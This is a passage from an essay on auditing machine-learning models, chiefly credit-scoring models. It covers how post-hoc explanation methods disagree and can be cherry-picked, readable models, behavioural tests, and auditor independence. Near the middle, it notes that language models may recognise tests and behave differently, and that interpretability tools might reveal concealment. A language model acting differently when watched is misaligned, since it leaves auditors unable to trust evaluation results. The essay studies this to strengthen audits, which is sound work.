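Another weakness of pre-registration is that a plan covers only what its author thought of. Follow-up tests address this. If the auditor notices halfway through that part-time work seems to matter, she should be free to pursue it with any method. She would label these results as exploratory and report how many methods she had tried. Such a test has no pass mark, so she can change it every year without being unfair to anyone. Barr wanted similar freedom for the stress test. Banking Dive reports that he proposed raising capital requirements directly and no longer tying them to the test, so that the Federal Reserve could redesign the test whenever risks changed.

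An exploratory result should not be enough to clear a model that has failed its planned test, or to condemn any model. If it could clear one, the developer could keep trying methods until one gave a favorable result, and an auditor who tries enough methods will eventually find something alarming. The auditor should instead write a second plan for the new suspicion and test it on cases that nobody has examined yet. This takes time, and a developer with a release date may not want to wait. The original plan could reserve part of the budget and some of the cases for a second round, so that the auditor would not have to negotiate for them after finding something the developer dislikes.

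## The case against counting explanations as audit evidence

A pre-registered plan stops an auditor from switching explanation methods, but the audit still relies on an explanation. Some researchers object to that no matter who chose the method or when. They want auditors to test what a model does and, where the stakes are high, developers to build models that people can understand directly.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) give the fullest version of the argument in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. The paper is narrower than its title suggests and discusses only post-hoc explanations of single decisions made by models that work from a table of facts about each person.

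### Cooperative and adversarial settings

The provider and the recipient of an explanation both want insight in a cooperative setting, such as when a company develops a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. A misleading explanation would hurt everyone involved, so nobody has a reason to prefer one.

When a bank refuses a loan, the setting is adversarial because the applicant could use the explanation against the bank. The bank therefore benefits from an explanation she cannot contest, whether or not it gives her any insight.

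One audit can contain both settings. A bank shares the auditor's interest in finding out why its model underestimates defaults, but has much less interest in finding out whether the model relies on a stand-in for sex. The argument applies far more to the second question than to the first.

### The steps of the argument

Bordt and colleagues first claim that a complex model's decision has no uniquely correct explanation, because every method adds its own assumptions. They compare this to clustering data when nobody knows the right clusters, where one can reject absurd answers but cannot say which of two sensible ones is more correct. They support the claim by argument rather than experiment, but the scorecard with two reference groups supports it even for a very simple model.

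The provider therefore has room to choose. It can even change the model, since many models may be about equally accurate. In one experiment, Bordt and colleagues trained a model of many decision trees on 1994 US census records, with 12 facts about each person, to predict who earned more than $50,000. The model was right 87 percent of the time on new cases. They then explained its prediction for one person with four methods. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the person's age, while a method based on counterfactuals attributed the most to capital gains.

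Researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual in a German credit dataset. They also trained one classifier on breast cancer data and another on the same data with random diagnoses. More troublingly, the two classifiers' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart, even though the first was 96 percent accurate and the second was useless. Both demonstrations used small public datasets, and readers mostly have to judge the results by eye from charts. They show that a provider can choose among different explanations, but not how often a real provider would find one that hid a problem.

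An examiner can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the model's decisions. With the source code and training data, she could also catch a faulty implementation or unreasonable settings, but she still could not show that the provider should have used a different sensible method. Bordt and colleagues argue for these limits but do not test them.

Later work suggests that even consistency checks leave room for choice. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a recent missed payment and anyone with an income below $20,000. It tells an applicant to whom both rules apply that the reason was the missed payment. This explanation passes a check of whether the missed payment was enough for a refusal, but fails a check of whether she would have been approved without it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*,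 show that common checks of these kinds can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, deliberately damaged explanations and found that some established quality measures gave the damaged versions higher scores. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, show that the number of queries required can also be an obstacle.

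The last step in Bordt and colleagues' argument is the most important for auditors. An examiner can check the explanations only if she can query the model, but then she could query it for discrimination directly and ignore the explanations. This step also rests on argument, since Bordt and colleagues did not compare auditors who had explanations with auditors who did not. They concede that what an examiner can establish by queries alone needs more research.

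Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, provide some of the missing support. Their theorem covers SHAP and any other method whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, and which treats additive models input by input. A case with one input shows the difficulty. Imagine a lending model that uses only income, gives an applicant a score of 60, and gives 50 on average. Her attribution for income has to be

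60 − 50 = +10

The attribution is +10 whether the model would raise a person's score to 65 or lower it to 55 if her income were slightly higher. Nobody can use the attribution to tell these two models apart, but one more query would distinguish them.

The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, provided that they are flexible enough, as most neural networks are. Take any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour. Let a be the lowest rate at which it recognises the first kind, across all the models considered, and b the lowest rate for the second. Then

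a + b ≤ 1

which a coin toss also achieves. This is a worst case, so attributions might still do better on models that people actually train. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on standard datasets and used SHAP to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP came close to guessing on both. LIME did better on simple tables of data but not on images.

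### Testing the decisions instead

A paired-input test submits two applications that differ in one respect and compares the decisions. It can settle a question on which attributions differ. For Merrick and Taly's imaginary hiring rule, SHAP attributed one man's acceptance either entirely to his sex or half to his ability to lift. An auditor could submit his application in four versions, one for each combination of sex and lifting ability, and compare the decisions.

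| | Lifts well | Lifts badly |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Accepted | Accepted |
| Woman | Rejected | Rejected |

When the auditor changes the inputs, the decision always changes with sex and never with lifting. The auditor has therefore found that the rule discriminates by sex without deciding how SHAP should work.

Testing a model by changing an application is harder in real cases. No woman in Merrick and Taly's population lifts well, so one of the four applications describes someone who doesn't exist in that population. A written rule still gives a dependable answer for that application, but a model trained on data may respond oddly to people unlike any in its records. Auditors should therefore start from real applicants and make plausible changes. If a lender's model never receives the applicant's sex, the auditor can't test the effect of changing it. The auditor can change part-time work to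 full-time work instead, which shows whether the model uses work status but not whether using it is unfair to women.

An auditor can test a model's behaviour by comparing outcomes across groups in several ways. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for loans, 50 of the women and 80 of the men would repay, and the model approves exactly those people. The model passes a test of equal opportunity, because women and men who would repay have the same chance of approval. It fails a test of equal approval rates, because it approves 50 percent of the women and 80 percent of the men. A developer could choose the measure that favours its model, much as it does with explanations, so behavioural tests also need plans fixed in advance.

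The law may make one kind of test more relevant than another. Shanklin and colleagues report that a 2026 rule removed Regulation B's effects test, which had allowed a finding of discrimination based on unequal results. The rule kept the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. For lenders under that regulation, a test that changes only the applicant's sex and compares the model's outputs now bears more directly on compliance than a gap in approval rates.

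Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that an examiner's tests may resemble some explanation methods. A paired-input test, for example, is close to a counterfactual explanation. To them, it matters that the examiner designs and runs the test, so their position is partly an argument for letting the auditor choose the method.

### Models built to be readable

The other alternative is to do without the complex model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model, so any other explanation is wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the recipient may not know which cases those are.

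A model's critics, like its defenders, can be misled by an explanation that doesn't match how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to approximate COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict reoffending. Because the simple model used race, ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If COMPAS had readable rules, ProPublica could have checked whether they used race.

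Rudin calls it a "myth" that a readable model must be less accurate when the data are made up of meaningful facts, such as credit records, though many developers assume this. She reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information.

Later studies mostly found that readable models perform only slightly worse than complex ones, with exceptions. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of readable additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that a small readable model performed about as well as a complex one on loans from Lending Club, an online lender. But Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable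 hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, found that plain scorecards can perform much worse. They also built a hybrid in which a model made of decision trees corrects a scorecard.

The table gives each model's AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case, such as a borrower who defaults, above a random negative one.

| Data | Plain linear model | Intermediate model | Complex model |
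|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 datasets (Selbæk and Hammer) | 0.883 | 0.900 (additive) | 0.917 |
| Credit card defaults in Taiwan (Kanziga and colleagues) | 0.719 | 0.776 (hybrid) | 0.775 |
| Owning a bank account in East Africa (Kanziga and colleagues) | 0.854 | 0.869 (hybrid) | 0.873 |

In Taiwan the hybrid closed the whole gap, but only part of the hybrid is readable. In the East African data, the unreadable part dominated the result 18 percentage points more often for rural people than for urban people, and 32 points more often for people with little schooling. Those groups would find it hardest to get a clear account of a decision.

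Outside lending, *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tested readable rules for deciding whether to use donated kidneys. The rules decided 93.5 percent of cases, but the average cost of the system's decisions was 9.1 percent higher than with a complex model. Whether that increase is small depends on how the errors affect patients.

A less drastic option is to keep the complex model but restrict it, for example so that more debt can never lower an applicant's predicted risk. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, tried this on five credit datasets and found that it lowered AUC by 0 to 2.9 percent, and typically by less than 0.2 percent on the large datasets. The restricted model is still not readable, but the auditor knows that the restriction holds for every possible applicant, which no number of tests could establish.

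Developers still have discretion when their models are readable. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reports that equally accurate readable models can contradict each other, so a developer could pick the one that looks most innocent. It would then have to use that model for its decisions, whereas a developer that picks an innocent-looking explanation can leave its model unchanged. A readable model can also leave open which reason to give a refused applicant, since even the fully readable scorecard allowed two answers.

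All these results come from tables of data. Nobody has built a readable model that can do the work of a frontier language model, so auditors of frontier models can use only the behavioural half of the proposal.

### What behavioural tests can miss

Behavioural tests cover only the inputs someone tries. Suppose an auditor takes 300 applicants at random, changes the sex on each application, and sees no decision change. She can be 95 percent confident that changing the sex would alter fewer than 1 in 100 decisions. But if the model discriminates only within a group that makes up 1 in 1,000 applicants, her sample has a 74 percent chance of containing none of them. With 3,000 applicants, the chance falls to 5 percent.

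The extra queries take little compute for a lending model. A large language model is harder to test, because users can type anything and there is no equivalent of a list of past applicants to represent what they will type next. This difficulty is a weak argument for explanations of single decisions, since each covers only one case. It is a better argument for methods that describe a whole model, including some interpretability tools.

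A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Developers' 2026 system cards, the safety reports published with new models, describe this as a growing problem. This is the only reply to Bordt and colleagues that is limited to large language models, which can detect clues about who is asking and why. A lending model receives a row of facts about an applicant and cannot recognise an audit, although the auditor still has to check that she is testing the model the bank actually uses.

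If a language model recognises tests, its good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and more tests of the same kind will not help. An interpretability tool might show whether the model's internal activity changes when it appears to notice a test, and researchers have begun to study whether such tools help auditors find hidden aims. Bordt and colleagues did not consider such tools, so their argument gives no reason to exclude them.

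### Reasons for applicants and leads for auditors

Lenders must give refused applicants reasons, whatever auditors use as evidence. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its circulars on those reasons in 2025, though RiskTemplate assumed otherwise in its guide. The statute and the official commentary on Regulation B remain, and the commentary requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

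Even if tests replaced explanations, a bank would therefore still have to write explanations, and somebody would have to check them. A plausible reason proves little by itself. In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, Zhou and Joachims looked for simple, statistically supported justifications for COMPAS's predictions about 1,235 defendants. They found at least one for more than 90 percent of the predictions, and in most cases they could have justified the opposite prediction as well. They could also easily justify most decisions of a model they had deliberately made racist.

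Shanklin and colleagues offer a partial solution. A general requirement for accuracy does not specify what an explanation should be accurate about, but the purpose of a particular explanation can narrow this down. Congress wanted refusal notices to discourage discrimination and to help people understand where their applications fell short. A regulator could use those aims to decide what a stated reason must mean. If that definition were precise enough, an auditor could test whether the stated reason was true without having to find the one true reason for the refusal.

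An auditor can also use an explanation as a lead and then confirm it with a test. This reply applies to any kind of model, and is strongest when there are too many possible tests to run them all. The credit model that Blattner and colleagues trained had 518 inputs, and so 133,903 pairs of inputs that might matter only in combination. If SHAP ranks part-time work high in many refusals, the auditor can change part-time to full-time on a fresh sample of applications and count how many decisions change. She wastes only one test if the lead is false, and she does not clear a developer because an explanation is reassuring.

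The choice of method still affects which tests an auditor thinks of. If she gets all her leads from the developer's preferred method, she may never look at part-time work. Her own choice may not be much better, since SHAP did little better than guessing in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues. She should therefore try several methods, treat their results as exploratory, and test anything suspicious that any of them turns up.

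## How far the choice of method changes the picture

Who chooses the explanation method matters mainly if different methods give different pictures of the same model. Researchers have compared methods mostly on models that use tables of facts about people, and have found plenty of disagreement over which facts counted most. They have rarely checked whether that disagreement would change an audit's verdict.

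### How researchers measure agreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who used post-hoc explanations at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because two of the methods, LIME and SHAP, measure different quantities. Most instead compared which inputs ranked highest, their order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome.

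Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, takes the k most important inputs in each explanation and calculates

feature agreement = (number of inputs on both lists) / k

Rank agreement counts only the shared inputs that are in the same position on both lists. Sign agreement counts only those that push the output in the same direction in both explanations, and signed rank agreement counts only those that meet both conditions. The other two measures compare the order of whichever inputs the user chooses. Rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both explanations.

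How much two explanation methods appear to agree depends heavily on the measure used. Suppose one method lists the main reasons for a refusal as income, card use, late payments and age of account, in that order. Another lists card use, income, late payments and number of loans. Feature agreement is 75 percent because three of the four reasons appear on both lists, but rank agreement is 25 percent because only late payments are in the same place on both.

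Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on eight models and four datasets. Two of the datasets were tables, one with seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants and the other with twenty facts about each of 1,000 German loan applicants.

For the defendants, feature agreement on the top five inputs was between 79 and 100 percent, according to Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*. This sounds high, but there were only seven inputs to choose from. Two lists of five drawn at random from seven would share, on average,

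5 × 5/7 ≈ 3.6 inputs

which is already 71 percent agreement. The methods agreed much less about order. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, Krishna and colleagues found several defendants whose inputs the two methods ranked in broadly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger for the loan applicants, perhaps because twenty inputs leave more room for it. It was also as strong or stronger for neural networks than for logistic regression, a simpler kind of model that adds up weighted inputs.

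The other two datasets were news sentences and photographs. For a small model that sorts the sentences by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP shared 95 percent of their top features when both used the same patches of the picture. But two methods that score every pixel separately had a rank correlation of 0.001, so their pixel rankings were almost unrelated.

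The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, practitioners used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. SHAP was the most popular choice. So habit may decide which explanation people see, even when nobody is trying to find a favourable one.

### Different questions or mistakes

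Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, not because either is wrong. Four of the six methods that Krishna and colleagues compared use the model's gradients, which are the slopes of its output with respect to each input. Gradient gives the slopes themselves, and SmoothGrad gives an average of them. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients also use the size of the input. On tabular data, Gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs consistently disagreed with each other.

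A simple model shows why. Suppose a lender calculates

score = 3 × savings in thousands of dollars + 1 × years in current job

and an applicant has $1,000 in savings and 20 years in her job. The slopes are 3 for savings and 1 for years in the job, so a method that reports slopes ranks savings first. Multiplying each slope by her own figure gives 3 for savings and 20 for the job, so the order is reversed. Both rankings are correct. The first tells her that another $1,000 in savings would help more than another year in the job, while the second tells her that most of her current score comes from her job.

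An auditor who gets two such rankings should decide whether the claim she is testing is about small changes or about contributions to the score, rather than ask which ranking is more accurate. She would likewise have to choose a reference group for the scorecard.

Other disagreements are mistakes. If two runs of SHAP with the same settings and reference group give different main reasons, at least one of them is a poor estimate. Mistakes are harder to identify when two methods differ in design, because nobody has a list of the true reasons to compare their results with. Researchers can still check whether the reasons a method gives have the expected consequences.

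### Commercial tools on credit models

The most detailed checks of this kind on credit models come from FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, and Stanford's business school. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested tools from seven companies and open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. Two of the researchers, Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, had also worked on the theoretical model of a regulator and a lender.

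The credit models predicted default from Americans' real credit records between 2009 and 2017. The complex models were a neural network and a model made of many decision trees, both with hundreds of inputs. Applicants were refused if their predicted risk was above 10 percent. For 3,000 refused applicants, the researchers compared nine sets of explanations, five from companies and four from open-source tools. Each tool listed four inputs as the main reasons for each refusal. The table shows the average number of these four reasons that two tools had in common.

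| Tools compared | Logistic regression | Complex models | Complex models, similar inputs grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 1.76 | 0.74 | 1.50 |
| SHAP tools | 2.40 | 1.29 | 1.80 |
| SHAP tools that ranked inputs by their push towards refusal | 2.38 | 1.79 | 2.25 |
| LIME tools | 1.14 | 0.31 | 1.51 |

An applicant given explanations by two of these tools for a complex model's decision would therefore usually find at most one reason on both lists. Chance cannot explain even this overlap, because two lists of four inputs drawn at random from hundreds would share fewer than 0.1 inputs on average.

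The SHAP tools differed partly because some ranked inputs by how far they pushed the applicant towards refusal, while others ranked them by the size of their effect in either direction. The second approach can list something that counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusing her. That makes it a poor choice for a refusal letter, although it would be reasonable for showing which inputs affected the score most.

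Some disagreements were also less serious than they looked. If one tool names payments 60 days late on a mortgage and another names payments 90 days late, the researchers' basic count treats these as different reasons, but an applicant would probably learn much the same from either. Blattner and colleagues therefore grouped the inputs into 14 types of information, which gave the figures in the last column. They conclude that most of the disagreement among the best tools disappears after allowing for such groups and for correlations between inputs. The grouping in the table removes less of it. For the SHAP tools that ranked inputs by how much they pushed towards refusal, the average number of unmatched reasons falls only from 2.21 to 1.75. Grouping by type of loan instead raises the number of shared reasons to 3.10, but with only four types, many of the matches could be coincidences.

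The researchers then checked whether the reasons matched the models' behaviour. If a tool has named the right four inputs, other people with nearly the same values on those inputs should usually be refused too. For the complex models, 4 percent of these people were accepted when the inputs came from SHAP tools that ranked inputs by how strongly they pushed the model towards refusal. The figure was 28 percent for LIME and 33 percent for inputs picked at random.

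LIME's design might explain this result, because it estimates how the output responds to changes near the applicant and was not meant to find similar applicants. But LIME also did badly on a second check, in which the researchers changed the four inputs it named, where possible in the applicant's favour. Changing these inputs lowered the predicted risk more than changing random inputs in only 56 percent of comparisons. LIME did much better on logistic regression. Its disagreement with SHAP on the complex models therefore seems to be partly error, and an auditor would have good reason to prefer the SHAP tools for those models.

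Even the best tools gave an incomplete account. Changing all four named inputs got at most 15 percent of the refused applicants approved by a complex model. Many applicants were far above the risk limit, and a list of four omits most of the model's hundreds of inputs.

Blattner and colleagues also tested whether tools could identify the inputs behind gaps between demographic groups, which is closer to what an auditor of discrimination wants to know. Some found inputs that accounted for much of the gap, while others did no better than picking inputs at random. No tool was best at every task. The tests were limited because the models were less polished than those lenders use and the credit bureau hid the exact meaning of some inputs from the companies. They still show that a badly chosen tool can miss what an audit is looking for, and that testing the tools first can reveal this.

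### Leaving a fact out of a counterfactual

Counterfactual explanations give a provider more room for choice than attributions do, because each one mentions only the facts it changes. Goethals and colleagues applied ten counterfactual algorithms to one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm found no explanation, and the others gave explanations that changed anywhere from one fact to all 14. According to one of the shortest, the applicant would have got the loan with other investments, while according to another, a bank account would have been enough.

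These two explanations have no fact in common, so the provider can keep any single fact out of the report. If it wants to avoid mentioning bank accounts, it can use the explanation about investments, and vice versa.

Brughmans and colleagues tested how often the choice of method could leave an input out of an explanation. They used ten counterfactual algorithms, SHAP and a method that produces if-then rules to explain decisions from 40 datasets. With two types of model and 200 cases for each, this gave 192,000 explanations. For models made of many decision trees, an average of 99.6 percent of inputs were missing from at least one of the ten counterfactuals for the same case. The lowest figure for any dataset was 96.6 percent.

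The average includes inputs that barely affect the model and are easy to leave out, but it is so close to 100 percent that providers must also have been able to leave out most of the important ones. Brughmans and colleagues also found that providers can often include a fact they want in an explanation, and concluded that the disagreement depends mainly on the dataset and the type of algorithm.

One example shows how the choice of algorithm could affect an audit. A model predicts that a woman earns less than $50,000 a year. Two of the algorithms find counterfactuals that change her sex along with several other facts. Two others change only her capital gains, from zero to $8,614. An auditor who treats any mention of sex as a warning sign would be suspicious after seeing the first two explanations and satisfied after seeing the others. Neither reaction is justified, because the first two don't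 show that changing her sex made any difference, given that other facts changed too, and the others don't show that the model ignores sex.

### What an auditor needs to see to detect cherry-picking

Hinns and colleagues give a formal definition of cherry-picking, which they limit to providers who break their own rule for choosing counterfactuals. They start with every explanation that the provider's models and methods can produce for a case. The provider's rule gives each explanation a score, such as minus the number of facts changed, and a fixed way of breaking ties turns the scores into a ranking. A reported explanation e is cherry-picked if

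rank(e) > 1

because the provider could have reported one that its own rule preferred.

An auditor can check this properly only if she has the code, the models, the settings, the random seeds and the rule for choosing an explanation. She can then generate all the explanations and see whether the reported one ranks first under that rule. Even then, her chance of noticing a hidden preference depends on the rule. In the test where a provider avoided any mention of sex, relationship or marital status, ten cases were enough to reveal this if the provider claimed to choose the explanation closest to the person's actual data, but not if it claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes. Many explanations change the same number of facts, so a provider can hide its preference by choosing among those tied for the fewest changes. Exact ties in distance are much rarer.

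An auditor who doesn't know the seeds cannot produce the full set of explanations, because another run might always find a new one. Quality scores cannot replace the full set, because they did not reliably identify the explanations produced under a ban on sensitive facts. Hinns and colleagues also found that quality varied even more between versions of the same method than between seeds.

An auditor who sees only the explanations can rarely detect anything wrong. Hinns and colleagues prove that detection is impossible when any model and any method might have produced them. She has a better chance if the provider says that it uses a simple type of model. For example, if the provider claims that its model adds up weighted inputs, but the explanations imply that a higher income gets women approved and men refused, something in the provider's account must be false, because a weighted sum of income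 and sex cannot treat income in opposite ways for the two sexes.

### When the developer also chooses the model

All the comparisons so far keep the model fixed and change the explanation. Sharma and colleagues studied how much an explanation can change when the developer picks a different model that is at least as accurate. They trained a standard model made of many decision trees on each of 23 datasets. They then searched automatically for alternative models and used SHAP to check whether the standard model's most important input was still among the top three in them.

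The results varied widely between datasets. For about a third, an hour's search found no model that was more accurate and had the input outside the top three. For about another third, the input had dropped out of the top three in almost every more accurate model. A search aimed directly at finding such a model succeeded for 15 of the 23 datasets. It took less than ten seconds on datasets about breast cancer, liver disease and diabetes, about two minutes on one of the two credit datasets, and about 55 minutes on the other. These times are only a rough guide to how exposed a dataset is, since they also depend on how long each model takes to train.

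Exposure depends mainly on how much the inputs overlap. If income and bank balance nearly always rise and fall together, one model can rely mostly on income and another mostly on the balance, with almost no difference in accuracy. But a model that ignores income will make worse predictions if no other input carries the same information. In simulations, Sharma and colleagues could reverse the direction of an input's apparent effect when other inputs carried the same information, but not when it was the only source. Similarly, with real data on heart disease, greater height seemed to raise the risk in some models and lower it in others.

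In these cases SHAP may be describing every model correctly, since the models use different inputs. Blattner and colleagues found the same pattern in lending. When SHAP tools ranked inputs by how strongly they pushed towards refusal, only about 30 percent of the reasons given for the neural network and the tree-based model matched, even though both models had the same applicants and data. A developer who is free to change the model can therefore still change the explanation, even when the explanation method is fixed.

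An auditor can't conclude that a model treats women and men equally just because a suspicious input has low importance. A developer might replace a model that relies on part-time work with one that relies on gaps in employment. SHAP values would correctly show that part-time work no longer matters, but women might be refused just as often. To find out, the auditor would have to compare the model's decisions for women and men.

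Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree about it. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) rewarded neural networks during training when two gradient methods gave similar explanations. Other methods then also agreed more. On a dataset of Californian house prices, LIME and SmoothGrad ranked 56 percent of pairs of inputs in the same order without this training and 79 percent with it. On an electricity dataset, the networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

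Such training may make a network behave more like a simple weighted sum, in which case the methods agree partly because their explanations have less room to differ. But Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that agreement does not in itself make a model easier to interpret. Agreement also does not show that a model is fair, because methods can agree perfectly about a discriminatory weighted sum. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that deliberate tampering can also mislead explanation methods.

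### Tools that read a network's activity

The only language model in these comparisons is the small one that sorts news sentences. An auditor of a frontier model may want to use interpretability tools instead of attributions, and these tools also involve choices. For example, two sparse autoencoders that differ only in the random numbers they start training from can divide the same model activity into different parts. One might have a single part that responds to all medical questions, while the other has separate parts for drugs and symptoms.

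An auditor searching for a part that becomes active when the model conceals something may find a convincing candidate in one autoencoder and none in another. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that the model never conceals anything, at least until she has repeated it with autoencoders trained from other starting points. The choice of autoencoder matters less if she only wants to know whether the activity contains some piece of information, because that information can be present in both autoencoders even if they spread it over different parts.

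A mechanistic explanation goes further and describes the steps by which a network computes its output. More than one such description can fit the same network. Suppose a network has to report whether exactly one of two statements, A and B, is true. It could check that at least one is true and that they are not both true:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

Or it could check for each of the two ways in which exactly one can be true:

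(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two procedures give the same answer in all four possible cases, so no behavioural test can distinguish them. An auditor with white-box access can look for the intermediate results, such as "A or B", but a large network may compute all of them, and then both descriptions fit its activity. She can also switch off the activity that seems to represent "A or B" and see whether the answers change. If they don't, the network may not use that step, or it may have a second route to the same answer.

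The two descriptions might serve an audit equally well if the auditor only wants to know what the network will do with inputs like those it has already seen, but they might not if she wants to know how it will behave when part of it is damaged or retrained. She again has to decide what she wants to know before she can say whether the disagreement matters. There is far less evidence on how often these choices would change the findings of a frontier model audit than there is on attributions for tabular data.

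### From different rankings to different verdicts

The closer a model is to an audit's pass mark, the more the choice of explanation method matters to the verdict. Suppose a lender passes if part-time work is among the top four reasons in fewer than 10 of 200 refusals. If one method lists it in 80 refusals and another in 50, they disagree about at least 30 applicants, but the lender fails with both. If the first method lists it in 8 refusals and the second in 12, they may disagree about only four applicants, but the lender passes with the first and fails with the second.

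Disagreements can also cancel out in the totals. The two methods might each list part-time work as a reason for 30 applicants, with no applicant on both lists. Both would give the lender the same result, 15 percent, but 60 people would receive different reasons depending on the method. Low agreement is therefore a more direct problem for refusal letters than for audits that count reasons across many decisions.

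Most of the evidence concerns how explanation methods rank a model's inputs. The measures that Krishna and colleagues introduced compare lists of inputs, as do the counts of shared reasons in the FinRegLab tests. Disagreement over whether an input counted for or against a decision comes closer to changing a verdict. One data scientist told Krishna and colleagues about two explanations of the same loan refusal. Bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in the first and against it in the second, and the data scientist was willing to trust the model's prediction only with the first.

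The strongest evidence that the choice of method can reverse an audit's verdict comes from counterfactual explanations, and it applies to audits that treat a fact's absence from an explanation as reassuring. Results from Brughmans and colleagues suggest that if a lender could pass by showing one explanation per applicant that doesn't mention sex, it could nearly always pass, whatever its model did. An auditor can avoid this mistake by drawing no conclusion from a missing fact.

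The evidence on attributions is mostly from constructed examples, such as the hiring rule for which SHAP attributed the result either to sex alone or to both sex and lifting ability. The experiments on changing the model show that an important input can often drop down the ranking, but they did not test whether the new models would pass an audit that the old ones failed. None of these studies set a pass mark for a claim and counted how often changing the method turned a pass into a fail.

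Researchers could run such a study with existing tools. They would need a large set of models, only some of them built to discriminate, and would have to fix the claim and the pass mark in advance. They could then audit every model with each method and count how often the verdict changes with the method and how often it is wrong. The second count matters because two methods that always agree could be missing the same discriminatory models.

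## Whether developers steer audits, and whether independence prevents it

Explanation methods disagree often enough that a developer could steer an audit by choosing among them. There is much less evidence that developers do this. There seems to be no well-documented case of a named developer running several explanation methods on an audited model and reporting only the most favorable result.

The lack of known cases does not mean that the practice is rare, because explanation shopping leaves no error for anyone to find. Suppose developers had shopped in 50 audits, and each case had a 1 in 100 chance of coming to light. The chance that nobody would know of a single one would be

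0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

Developers may also have had little reason so far to pick explanation methods that favor them, since few audits have depended on explanations. The closest evidence comes from audits in which the audited party could influence something else, such as who the auditor was, what the auditor saw or what the public could read.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

One experiment on this subject was run in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute must hire an outside firm to audit their emissions. Each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor, who reported the readings to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system on 473 factories, conducted with the regulator.

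The researchers chose about half of the factories at random, randomly assigned each one an auditor, and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent agencies then repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under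 the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The experiment is strong evidence that an auditor who depends on the audited party will bias results in its favour. It is weaker evidence about explanation methods, because the auditors in Gujarat falsified readings. A factory's emissions have a true value that an engineer with the right equipment can measure again. But if a bank's auditor chose a reference group to please the bank, a second auditor who repeated the calculation would get the same answer. Random assignment and central payment therefore carry over better than rechecking, since both remove the auditor's reason to please the bank. However, the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how well assignment and payment would have worked without the rechecks.

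Frontier AI has no equivalent of Gujarat's central fund. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic acknowledged in announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better.

### Companies that change their financial auditor

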